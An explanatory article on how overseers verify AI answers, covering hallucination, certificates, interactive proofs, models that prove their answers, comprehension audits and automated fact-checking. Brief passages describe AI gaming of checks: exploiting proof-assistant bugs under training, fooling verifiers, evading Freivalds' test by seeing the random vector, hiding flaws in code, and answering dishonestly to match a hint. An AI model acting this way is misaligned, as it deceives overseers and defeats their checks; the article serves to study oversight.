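# How overseers verify AI answers: external checks and the reading of model internals

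## What an overseer checks, and with what evidence

AI systems now answer questions that the people asking could not have answered themselves, and an overseer has to decide whether to accept each answer. The overseer may be a person or group, such as an engineer reading an AI-written repair plan, or another computer system, such as a program that marks a model's answers to ten thousand maths problems overnight. Overseers can look for evidence outside the model or inside it. An external check tests a claim against something the model did not produce or cannot alter, such as a published source, a measurement or a program run. An internal check examines the numbers the model computes with, called its internals, for signs that an answer is wrong or that the model does not represent it as true.

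### Grading answers and using them

Oversight happens during training and later, when someone uses the finished model and has to act on a single answer. In training, after a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers grade its answers and adjust it to make answers with good grades more likely. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes two common forms of grading, one based on human preference and the other on "verifiable rewards". Developers use verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, where correctness matters and a program can often do the marking.

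When a grader accepts false answers during training, the model becomes more likely to produce answers of that kind, whereas a user who accepts a false answer acts on only that one. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on feedback became more persuasive to their graders but no more accurate. Users work alone, often in a hurry, and like anyone reviewing answers, they make mistakes. Yet Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that most research on verifying model outputs either serves training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

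Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at a given task. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs a yes or no for whether the company broke each of many laws. Checking those answers by hand would require reading the records. There are several schemes for avoiding this, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

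### What a language model produces

A language model takes in text and outputs more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. The model computes these probabilities with a network of simple units arranged in layers. Training sets the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. In ordinary use the weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text, change.

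Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as long lists of numbers that a model computes between its input and output words. They are hard to interpret because they result from training, and no engineer assigned them meanings. Researchers can still search them for patterns, for instance by training a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict whether a statement is true.

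Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. This reasoning is output, like the answer itself, and doesn't show the model's internals directly. It may or may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the process that produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier findings that a chain of thought can omit factors that biased the answer. An overseer can still check each step of the explanation without assuming that it records what the model did.

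### Why fluent text is weak evidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and a year, formatted like a normal citation, and none got the title or the year right.

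Kalai and colleagues start with the first phase of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of the text it sees. A wrong birthday looks just as much like ordinary text as the right one. They then give the model a yes-or-no task, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. The model counts as answering yes if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice its error rate on the yes-or-no task, less some correction terms that are small in cases like this one. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates and only one right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays after this phase is at least a fifth.

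Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know" in such cases. Most tests discourage this, according to Kalai and colleagues, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Overseers are therefore partly responsible for the habit of confident guessing that models learn during training.

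Readers are poor at spotting when a model is guessing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from three since-superseded models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They scored these ratings by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own computed probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about correctness that was missing from the models' prose. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, which limits the finding, but people who ask an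 AI system for help usually don't either.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that fabrications had become less common, though leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. As accuracy rises, fluent answers are more often true, but the remaining wrong answers are fluent too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated AI advisors as more persuasive and more reliable than human ones. The advantage of true claims over false ones was clearest when a human was persuading them.

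Users may also check an answer less when it looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude. In those that produced a document, code or similar output, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context than in other conversations. The study is correlational, and some of these users may have checked the output outside the chat, where Anthropic could not see it.

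### Five claims in a report to a water utility

In this invented example, a city water utility asks an AI system how to reduce the number of burst pipes and receives a well-written report recommending a programme of coating and repair. Before spending money, the utility's managers have to assess five claims.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| 1. A cited study found that a coating halves pipe corrosion. | A source: the study itself |
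| 2. The proposed repair schedule breaks no crew or budget limit. | A test against the utility's own limits |
| 3. Bursts will fall by 20% within two years. | The outcome, after two years |
| 4. The main cause of corrosion is stray electric current. | For this staff, none of whom can judge the matter, only argument |
| 5. The model has reported everything it found that speaks against the plan. | Only evidence about the model itself |

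The first claim is only that the study exists and reports a halving, which anyone can check by looking it up. The study may not settle the separate claim that the coating would work as well on this city's pipes, in its soil.

The utility can check the schedule without an outside authority, because it knows how many crews it has and what it can spend. A short program can compare every line of the schedule with those figures.

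The overseer can eventually check the forecast against what happens, but too late to help with the decision. Even then the result could be ambiguous. If the city has about 100 bursts a year and they occur independently, chance alone will commonly move the annual count by ten or so in either direction, and a mild winter could move it further. A fall of 20% would make the forecast correct without showing that the plan caused the fall. Outcomes help most in building a track record, because a utility that has scored fifty earlier forecasts has some evidence of how reliable the next one is.

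Stray current is electricity that leaks into the ground, for example from a tram line, and corrodes metal pipes. The staff can ask the model for its reasons, look for gaps in them, and ask a second system to argue the other side. But these steps only produce arguments, which the staff would have to judge without knowing enough about the subject.

Claim 5 is about the model, so an overseer assessing it needs to distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model believes. *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes this distinction and attributes failures of truthfulness to either lack of capability or dishonesty. "Belief" here need not imply anything about consciousness. In an example from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when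 asked and also use that belief in related situations. The paper defines lying as making a statement that differs from the belief, with the intent that the receiver take the statement as true.

An answer can have either property without the other. A model trained on texts that overstate the role of stray current could report claim 4 honestly and be wrong. If a model's internal evidence pointed to acidic soil but it wrote "stray current" because the managers' question hinted at it, the model would be dishonest, though its answer might be right by luck. An expert who dug up the pipes would learn the real cause but not whether the model had been honest.

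No external check can settle claim 5 directly. A log of the documents the model opened shows what it could have found. If one of them contains a serious objection that the report omits, the claim is doubtful. The absence of such a document is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the model may have thought of an objection itself without writing it down. Some researchers use the term "inaccessible information" for things a model may know that nobody can check directly. The overseer then has to rely on evidence about the model: its behaviour under questioning, its record in cases where the truth is known, and its activations.

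### Two ways to decide wrongly

An overseer can accept a false claim (false acceptance) or reject a true one (false rejection). Rejecting every claim prevents false acceptance but makes the AI system useless, so any method of checking must be judged on how often it leads to each error.

Claim 2 shows how they trade off. Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the organiser of a conference checks its schedule against one requirement picked at random. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, the check catches the fault with probability at least 1/*J*, however clever the system that wrote the schedule. Soundness is a guaranteed limit on the chance of accepting a wrong answer, whatever the answerer does.

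Suppose the utility's schedule has to respect 200 separate limits. If it breaks 20 of them, 29 random checks bring the chance of missing every fault below 5%. If it breaks only one, a single random check has a 0.5% chance of finding it, so the engineer might as well check the whole list. But an engineer who wrongly flags a sound entry once in every hundred checks has only about a 13% chance of getting through a faultless schedule without a false alarm. In the protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose, one failed check means rejection. A real engineer would recheck the flagged entry, which takes time, or hand the job to a program that does not get tired.

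### What makes a claim hard to verify

A claim is hard to verify if the overseer cannot settle it directly with an acceptable amount of effort. The effort required varies widely. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) places Sudoku near the easy end, since a filled grid is trivial to check however long it took to fill, and the claim that a piece of code has no security flaws near the hard end, since checking it can require a full audit. Factual recall poses a different problem, because checking a remembered fact takes essentially the same knowledge as remembering it (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025). This makes claim 1 harder to verify than claim 2 for an overseer with no source to hand.

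Two claims about the same subject can take very different amounts of work to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures this work in logic puzzles by the smallest number of clues that together rule out a proposed answer. One wrong answer may contradict a single clue, while another can be ruled out only by combining several. Confirming a claim can also take more work than refuting it. One double-booked crew is enough to show that the utility's schedule fails, but confirming that it works requires checking every limit.

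Extra information can make a claim easier to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks whose answers an overseer can verify as they stand, tasks whose answers become verifiable with further context, and tasks with no efficient check. It likens the added context to a certificate, which in the theory of computation is information that makes a claim easy to check. The factors of a large number, for example, make it easy to confirm that the number is not prime. For claim 1, a page reference into the study serves as the certificate. The saving recurs with each reader because, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues, an author does the work of structuring an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

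A claim can also be much harder to check when the overseer doesn't know the right method. For example, a randomised test called Freivalds' check offers a shortcut for verifying the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a task that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* lists among those with no shortcut. To test whether *A* times *B* equals *C*, the checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five independent rounds at most about 3% of the time.

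The same is true of expertise and money. Claim 4 is hard for this utility to check this week. A city with a corrosion engineer on staff could send her to take electrical measurements along the pipes, and the claim would move into the same group as claim 2. The managers could also hire a consultant if the repair budget were large enough to justify the fee. Where no single expert can settle a question, several may still narrow it down. A soil chemist who knows nothing about stray current, for example, might still be able to rule out acidic soil. Judgments that a given option is not the answer are called complementary labels, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to use them to estimate an AI system's accuracy without a full set of correct answers.

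## Whether checking a claim requires knowing why it is true

A person who asks "why" about a model's claim may be asking any of three things. Suppose a model tells a manager at a water utility that stray current is corroding the utility's pipes. If she asks why the claim is true, she wants an explanation involving electricity, soil and iron. If she asks why the model said it, the explanation involves the texts the model learned from, the wording of her question and the computation that produced its answer. Once an engineer has measured voltages along the pipes, she can also ask why the check can be trusted, that is, why the readings would probably have been different if the claim were false.

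Someone can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. A corrosion chemist may know exactly how stray current corrodes iron but have no idea how a language model works. A researcher might trace the model's answer to a hint in the manager's question without learning whether the answer is true. A technician who doesn't understand how a meter works can still take good readings with it, because its designers understood it.

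Verifying a claim always requires a good reason to trust the check, though the overseer can rely on someone else to know that reason. Only some cases also require knowing why the claim is true or why the model made it. The clearest cases that don't are in mathematics.

### Certificates and random tests

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 as factors of the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1. Multiplying them by hand takes a few minutes and proves that the number is not prime, even to someone who does not know how Cole found them. The factors also explain, in a sense, why the number is not prime, but a check can show that a claim is true without explaining why. In 1876 Édouard Lucas had used a test that produces no factors to show that the same number is not prime, so his readers knew that factors existed but not what they were.

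Cole's factors are a certificate. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes two machines. One may take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem to find the certificate, while the other must check it in a time that grows far more slowly. The checking machine cannot ask the other machine questions and only reads what it is given, like someone reading a proof in a book.

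Freivalds' test of a matrix product needs nothing from the answerer except the answer. Suppose *A* and *B* are 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers and a model gives *C* as their product. Each of the million entries in *C* takes 1,000 multiplications, so recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion. The test instead compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, where *r* is a random list of zeros and ones. Computing *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* takes at most a million multiplications each, or at most three million in all.

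Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. If the entry of *C* in row *j* and column *k* is wrong, switching the number in position *k* of *r* from 0 to 1, with the other numbers fixed, changes the gap between the two results in row *j* by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore cannot be zero both times, so at least one of the two equally likely values exposes the mistake. Ten independent tests reduce the chance of missing it to at most 1 in 1,024 and take about 30 million multiplications, or 3% of the work of recomputing. With exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes.

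A failed test identifies a row that contains an error but doesn't show how the error arose, and a passed test doesn't explain why any entry has its value.

### Proofs by questioning

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a checker who can ask questions may be able to settle them. In a standard teaching example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. She will be right every time if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty right answers he has excellent reason to believe that the colours differ, even though he still can't see any difference.

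This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can do only a modest amount of computation. The verifier's procedure must be sound, meaning that even the cleverest prover is unlikely to convince it of a false claim, and complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince it of any true one. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) contrasts this with a traditional proof, a fixed text that a reader can check step by step with no chance of error.

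A verifier can check many more claims if it can ask questions and doesn't need certainty. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is deciding who wins with best play from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The verifier can check the answer without following the winning strategy. Thaler gives the example of a mobile phone that monitors a powerful and possibly malicious supercomputer.

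Some interactive proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. In Thaler's example, Alice has published a scrambled version of her password, made with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. She later wants to convince Bob that she is the person who published it. If she sent him the password, he could scramble it and compare the results, but he could also impersonate her from then on. A zero-knowledge proof lets her convince him that she knows the password without revealing anything that would help him work it out.

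A conversation can convince a verifier without informing them. The usual way to show this is to ask whether the verifier could have produced the record of the conversation alone. The colour-blind man could have, by tossing a coin twenty times and writing the matching answer beside each result, so the record cannot have taught him which ball is red. He is convinced because he tossed the coin himself and kept each result hidden until his friend had answered. A stranger who reads the same record cannot tell whether that happened, and so should not be convinced by it.

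So an overseer can have overwhelming grounds for accepting a claim without knowing why it is true. But in each of these examples, the claim is precise enough to define mathematically what would make it false. Nobody knows how to write such a protocol for a claim about stray current. Practical systems like those Thaler surveys mostly certify that a computer performed a requested computation correctly. If a company used one to prove that an answer came from running a certain model on a certain question, the answer could still be false.

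### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, tried to build interactive proofs into AI systems. In their example, a student gets the answer 42 from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The score is an average over many questions, so he can't tell from it whether this answer is correct. They train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, a short program that a person has written and shown to be sound. Soundness has to hold for every question and every possible prover, including provers that know the program's code.

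The idea was tested on greatest common divisors. For example, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and the certificate is a pair of integers, 4 and −5, for which 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. A checker confirms the arithmetic and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the model had answered 6, which also divides both numbers, it could not have found a certificate, because every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

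The researchers trained four versions of a small model (6.3 million weights) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using a different method for each, and tested every version on 1,000 new pairs.

| What the model trained on | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | (no proofs) |
| Answers with accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice against the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
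| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps written out | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In this task a wrong answer cannot pass the check, so the only remaining error is rejecting a right one. The best version gave a right answer without a valid proof in 2.6% of cases, and the version trained on bare proofs did so in 38.5%. In those cases, a user who accepts only proved answers has to ask again or go without an answer.

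The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor by repeated division. Amit and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned to copy out those steps. If it had, it could have proved its answers only for pairs that need no more steps than the training examples showed. It also proved answers for some pairs that need more. What it does instead remains unexplained, but a user can rely on an answer without knowing, because the proof is just as good whatever produced it.

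Verifiers are difficult to supply because a person has to write one for each task and prove that it is sound. With current methods, each task also needs its own trained model. Amit and colleagues note that developers have since begun training models against automatic checkers on a large scale, using verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. These checks usually happen during training, and the user gets the answer without a proof.

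### Somebody has to know why the check works

An overseer can carry out every step of Freivalds' test correctly and get no protection from it. Suppose the model sees her random list *r* before writing down *C*. It can then put any number of errors in the columns of *C* that correspond to zeros in *r*, and *C* will still pass. The test's guarantee depends on *C* being fixed before the model sees *r*. The overseer's arithmetic is the same either way, so only someone who understands why the test works would notice the problem.

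A check with a good record can fail in the same way. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes small neural networks trained to verify claims. Some trained with a prover that cooperated with them, and others with one that tried to get its claims accepted whether or not they were true. The researchers then froze each verifier and trained a new prover solely to convince it. Precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) fell to zero for the verifiers trained with a cooperative prover and stayed perfect for the others. These were toy problems, but the verifiers that failed had trained only with a prover that never tried to fool them, and nothing in their record up to then would have revealed the weakness.

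Most people who use a check rely on someone else's analysis of why it works. A machine can do some of that analysis. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses Isabelle/HOL to formalise a procedure central to many interactive proofs. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules.

The proof assistant could itself have a bug. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on the use of AI output, addresses this concern for Rocq, another proof assistant. It argues that a bug in Rocq's kernel, the core that verifies the rest of the system, is very unlikely because experts have put hundreds of years of combined work into the program. It adds that a faulty proof would have to hit exactly that bug to be accepted. This second argument is weaker if the proofs come from a model trained on whether the proof assistant accepts its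 proofs, because such training rewards the model whenever it happens to exploit a bug.

Mathematicians and philosophers argued over a similar case after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Part of the proof required checking well over a thousand configurations, which was far too much work to do by hand, so a computer did it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A person could survey earlier proofs from beginning to end, he argued, but accepting this one meant relying on the empirical claim that the computer had worked properly. Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying a proof is only how people find out that it is correct, so a new way of finding out doesn't change what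 a proof is.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the whole proof of the four colour theorem, including the computer part, that he had checked with Coq (now called Rocq). This left little room for doubt about the theorem. Better checking could address Tymoczko's worry, which was about why the check can be trusted. But many mathematicians had also complained that the proof gave them no feeling for why four colours are enough, and Gonthier's work did not address that complaint.

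### Reliable sources and opaque systems

Outside mathematics, people take most of what they know on the word of others. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. If relying on others in this way doesn't give people knowledge, then nobody knows most of modern science. Understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge. In an example by Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his small son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He therefore doesn't understand why the house burned down, and he couldn't say what would have prevented it.

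The boy's case fits reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how the process works. Formal logic can accommodate this idea too. In *A logic of interactive proofs*, Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021) treat having run an interactive proof as a reason for knowing something, alongside a formal proof or a direct observation.

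The philosopher Juan Durán and his co-authors have applied reliabilism to computer systems too complicated for anyone to follow, under the name computational reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that scientists can gain knowledge from a computer simulation they cannot inspect step by step, provided they have evidence that it is reliable. That evidence comes from tests of the program against its specification and against the world, checks on whether the result survives changes in the assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgment. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the argument to algorithms in general. It argues against the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output when they have access to its inner workings.

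*Beyond transparency* illustrates the difference between the two positions with an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. On the transparency view, someone who can follow how the algorithm reached its verdict on a suspect is justified in believing that verdict. A computational reliabilist finds from the evidence that the algorithm is unreliable and concludes that nobody is justified in believing any of its verdicts. The example is a fair warning against treating knowledge of why a system gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. A defender of transparency could reply that people often discover that such a system is unreliable by looking inside it, for example by finding that it responds to the lighting in a photograph.

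Reliabilism has an old difficulty, called the generality problem, that matters more for language models than for simulations. A reliability rate belongs to a type of process, and every answer belongs to many types. The water utility's model may be right 95% of the time on questions in general, 80% on engineering and 50% on corrosion in clay soil, and reliabilism doesn't specify which rate applies to a given answer. Choosing the type is fairly easy for a simulation of airflow over a wing, because it does the same job repeatedly. A chatbot may never have received the manager's question before. Proofs like those of Amit and colleagues avoid the difficulty because soundness covers each answer separately. For everything else, the overseer has to argue that the past cases resemble the present one.

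Knowing why the model said something can help with that argument. If the manager learned that the model had worked from soil surveys of her own city, she would have better reason to apply its record on soil questions. Researchers have gone further with small models, using their internals to prove limits on how they can behave. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) says this work gives stronger guarantees than its own method, which questions models from outside, but does not yet scale to the problems and models the paper studies. For now, overseers of large models have to rely on weaker evidence.

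### What a passed check leaves out

A check covers the claim as someone stated it, which may not be the claim that matters. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software for drones that came with a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed that two objects were flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. The paper calls this kind of error, proving the wrong thing, far more likely than a fault in the proof assistant. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the error. Finding it requires comparing the assumptions with how drones fly, which takes knowledge of the subject.

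Understanding also matters once a claim has passed and people start to build on it. Suppose the utility's repair schedule satisfies every limit, and then a main bursts in the second week and takes two crews away. A manager who knows why the schedule puts the northern district first can rearrange it in an hour, but one who knows only that it passed has to ask the model for another schedule and check that from the start. This may be acceptable if the model is available and the checks take little effort, but it can cause serious problems in software, where people change the same code over years.

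*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes making this kind of understanding a condition for continuing work at AI companies, where models now write most new code. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were then worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster.

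In an audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team responsible. They then call the team to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. The auditors judge what the team understood when they approved the work, so anything they have learned since doesn't count. If the team fails, no system that depends on the work can be released until they have learned what they didn't understand. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything.

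The auditors would check a random sample of contributions. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, and the auditors would do better to look for warning signs, such as code that no person had commented on.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* requires a thorough grasp of the design, code and process of research, and a good familiarity with the results. It requires people to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour only as far as the field as a whole can. A team could therefore pass with very little idea why its model gives the answers it does. This concession is sensible because every team would currently fail a stricter test.

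The proposal's claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless is too strong. An engineer who accepts a matrix product after twenty independent runs of Freivalds' test has good evidence that it is correct, because a wrong product would pass them all less than one time in a million. The claim is much more plausible for research, where contributions rarely come with a full statement of what they should do, and where only the people approving them can notice that a test measured the wrong thing.

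Nobody has yet shown that the audits would catch faults. The evidence for the proposal is that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while reviewers write fewer comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but it doesn't show how much harm results. People can understand a piece of work well and still miss a flaw that a model has hidden in it, so the proposal is to use the audits in addition to tests of the work itself.

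## Checking claims against sources

Few claims in an AI system's answer come with a certificate or can be proved by questioning, but the overseer can look up published evidence on many of the others. She splits the answer into single claims and, for each one, looks for a source that the model did not write. She checks whether the source exists, is reliable and supports the claim, and she records which claims remain unsupported.

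### One sentence from the utility's report

Suppose the sentence behind claim 1 reads, "A 2019 study found that epoxy coating halves pipe corrosion, which makes it the best value for the city's mains." It contains at least four claims: the study exists, it dates from 2019, it found that the coating halves corrosion, and the coating is the best value for the mains. The manager writes out each claim so that it makes sense on its own, replacing "it" with "epoxy coating". If she skipped this step, she might accept the claim about value because the study is real, even though the researchers may never have examined value.

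She then gets the study itself from the journal or a library, because the model wrote both the summary and any quotations in the report. If the report gives a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, she can check whether it leads to a paper with the right title and authors. A bad link doesn't prove the claim false, so she searches for the title before giving up. In *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers to medical questions, the reviewers allowed for links that led to the wrong source when that source still contained the information.

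If the overseer finds the paper, she may learn that after a year, corrosion had eaten 0.40 mm into bare steel and 0.20 mm into coated steel. The coated steel corroded half as much, but the researchers tested flat plates in a tank of salt water, and the utility's pipes lie in clay, so the evidence doesn't establish the claim about "pipe corrosion".

To judge reliability, she asks how many plates the researchers tested, who paid for the work, whether anyone has repeated it and whether the journal has retracted it. Even a reliable study may be the wrong one for her decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose.

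Her final record has one supported entry, which is that corrosion halved on plates in salt water. She writes "no source found" beside "halves corrosion on buried pipes" and "best value". A reader of the original sentence would probably have assumed the citation covered all of it.

Programs that apply fixed rules can do parts of this work. Language models can attempt the rest, but their judgements may be wrong.

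| Step | What fixed rules can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | Where sentences begin and end | Whether each claim keeps its meaning |
| Find a source | Which searches someone ran | Which searches might find contrary evidence |
| Confirm that it exists | Whether the link opens and the title matches | Whether a near match is the intended source |
| Confirm that it supports the claim | Whether an exact quotation or figure appears | Whether the passage means what the claim does |
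| Judge reliability | Its date and any listed retraction | Its methods, its independence and its fit to the case |
| Record the gaps | Which claims have no source | Which gaps matter for the decision |

### Automated checks of long answers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the procedure into a score. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split the answers into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, working from a machine-made draft. Other freelancers then looked for each fact in Wikipedia. For an answer *y* and a source *C*, the score is

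*f*(*y*) = (atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in *y*)

A system's FActScore is the average percentage of facts in its answers that Wikipedia supports, excluding questions it declines. An answer with 30 facts, 21 of them supported, scores 70%. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so checking whole sentences would have meant marking each of these either right or wrong. When two freelancers labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

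The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version of the method using open models, restates these assumptions. They are reasonable for dates and places in biographies, but much less so for research on corrosion, where studies conflict and one number may decide the purchase.

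The freelancers' work cost about $4 an answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia, gives them to a language model along with one atomic fact, and asks whether the fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant's score came within two percentage points of the human score. It could come this close while mislabelling far more than 2% of facts, because wrongly accepted facts and wrongly rejected ones cancel out in the average. For example, labelling every fact at random would give a score of about 50%, only eight points from ChatGPT's 58%. The automatic version is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to helping an overseer decide about one fact.

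ChatGPT gave its own biographies a score of 90% when it judged them from memory and 65% when it had the retrieved passages. *SAGE* (2025) reports a similar comparison for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which marked 81% of its own answers to one set of questions as correct without a search and 64% with one. Comparing the answers with reference answers gave a score of 0.63.

Wikipedia doesn't cover most subjects, so SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses a web search engine. A language model splits the answer into individual facts, writes several search queries for each one, reads the results and decides whether they support it. SAFE's developers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it matched human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When they rechecked 100 of the disagreements, they agreed with SAFE in 76. The human labels came from the FActScore biographies, which freelancers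 had checked using only Wikipedia, so some disagreements may reflect the difference in sources.

More searching can also mislead the judge. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE ran five searches and, based on repetitive snippets, credited the film *City of God* with 50 Academy Award nominations instead of four. Another method, BAFE, ran one search, processed the top five results carefully and got the answer right. BAFE also agreed with human raters more often overall than SAFE did.

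Other successors change what gets checked. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), which compares several of them, VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so advice and opinion don't count as errors. DnDScore studies how to split claims while adding the context they need to make sense alone. The added context could itself be wrong, like the date in "the 2019 epoxy trial halved corrosion." FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and reads whole documents instead of snippets. To save effort, it also skips the search for some claims the model is already confident about, so those claims get no external check.

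Splitting an answer into claims seems to cause less trouble than retrieving sources and judging the claims against them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 others made no sense out of context.

### Audits of the sources that AI systems cite

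An overseer can also start by checking the sources that the system itself cites. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web addresses exist. Their program requested each page and, if it failed to load, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An old copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was none, this suggested that the model had invented the address. Across ten systems, 5% to 18% of addresses failed to load, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues consider these estimates low, although the method also counts a real page as invented if it no longer loads and was never archived.

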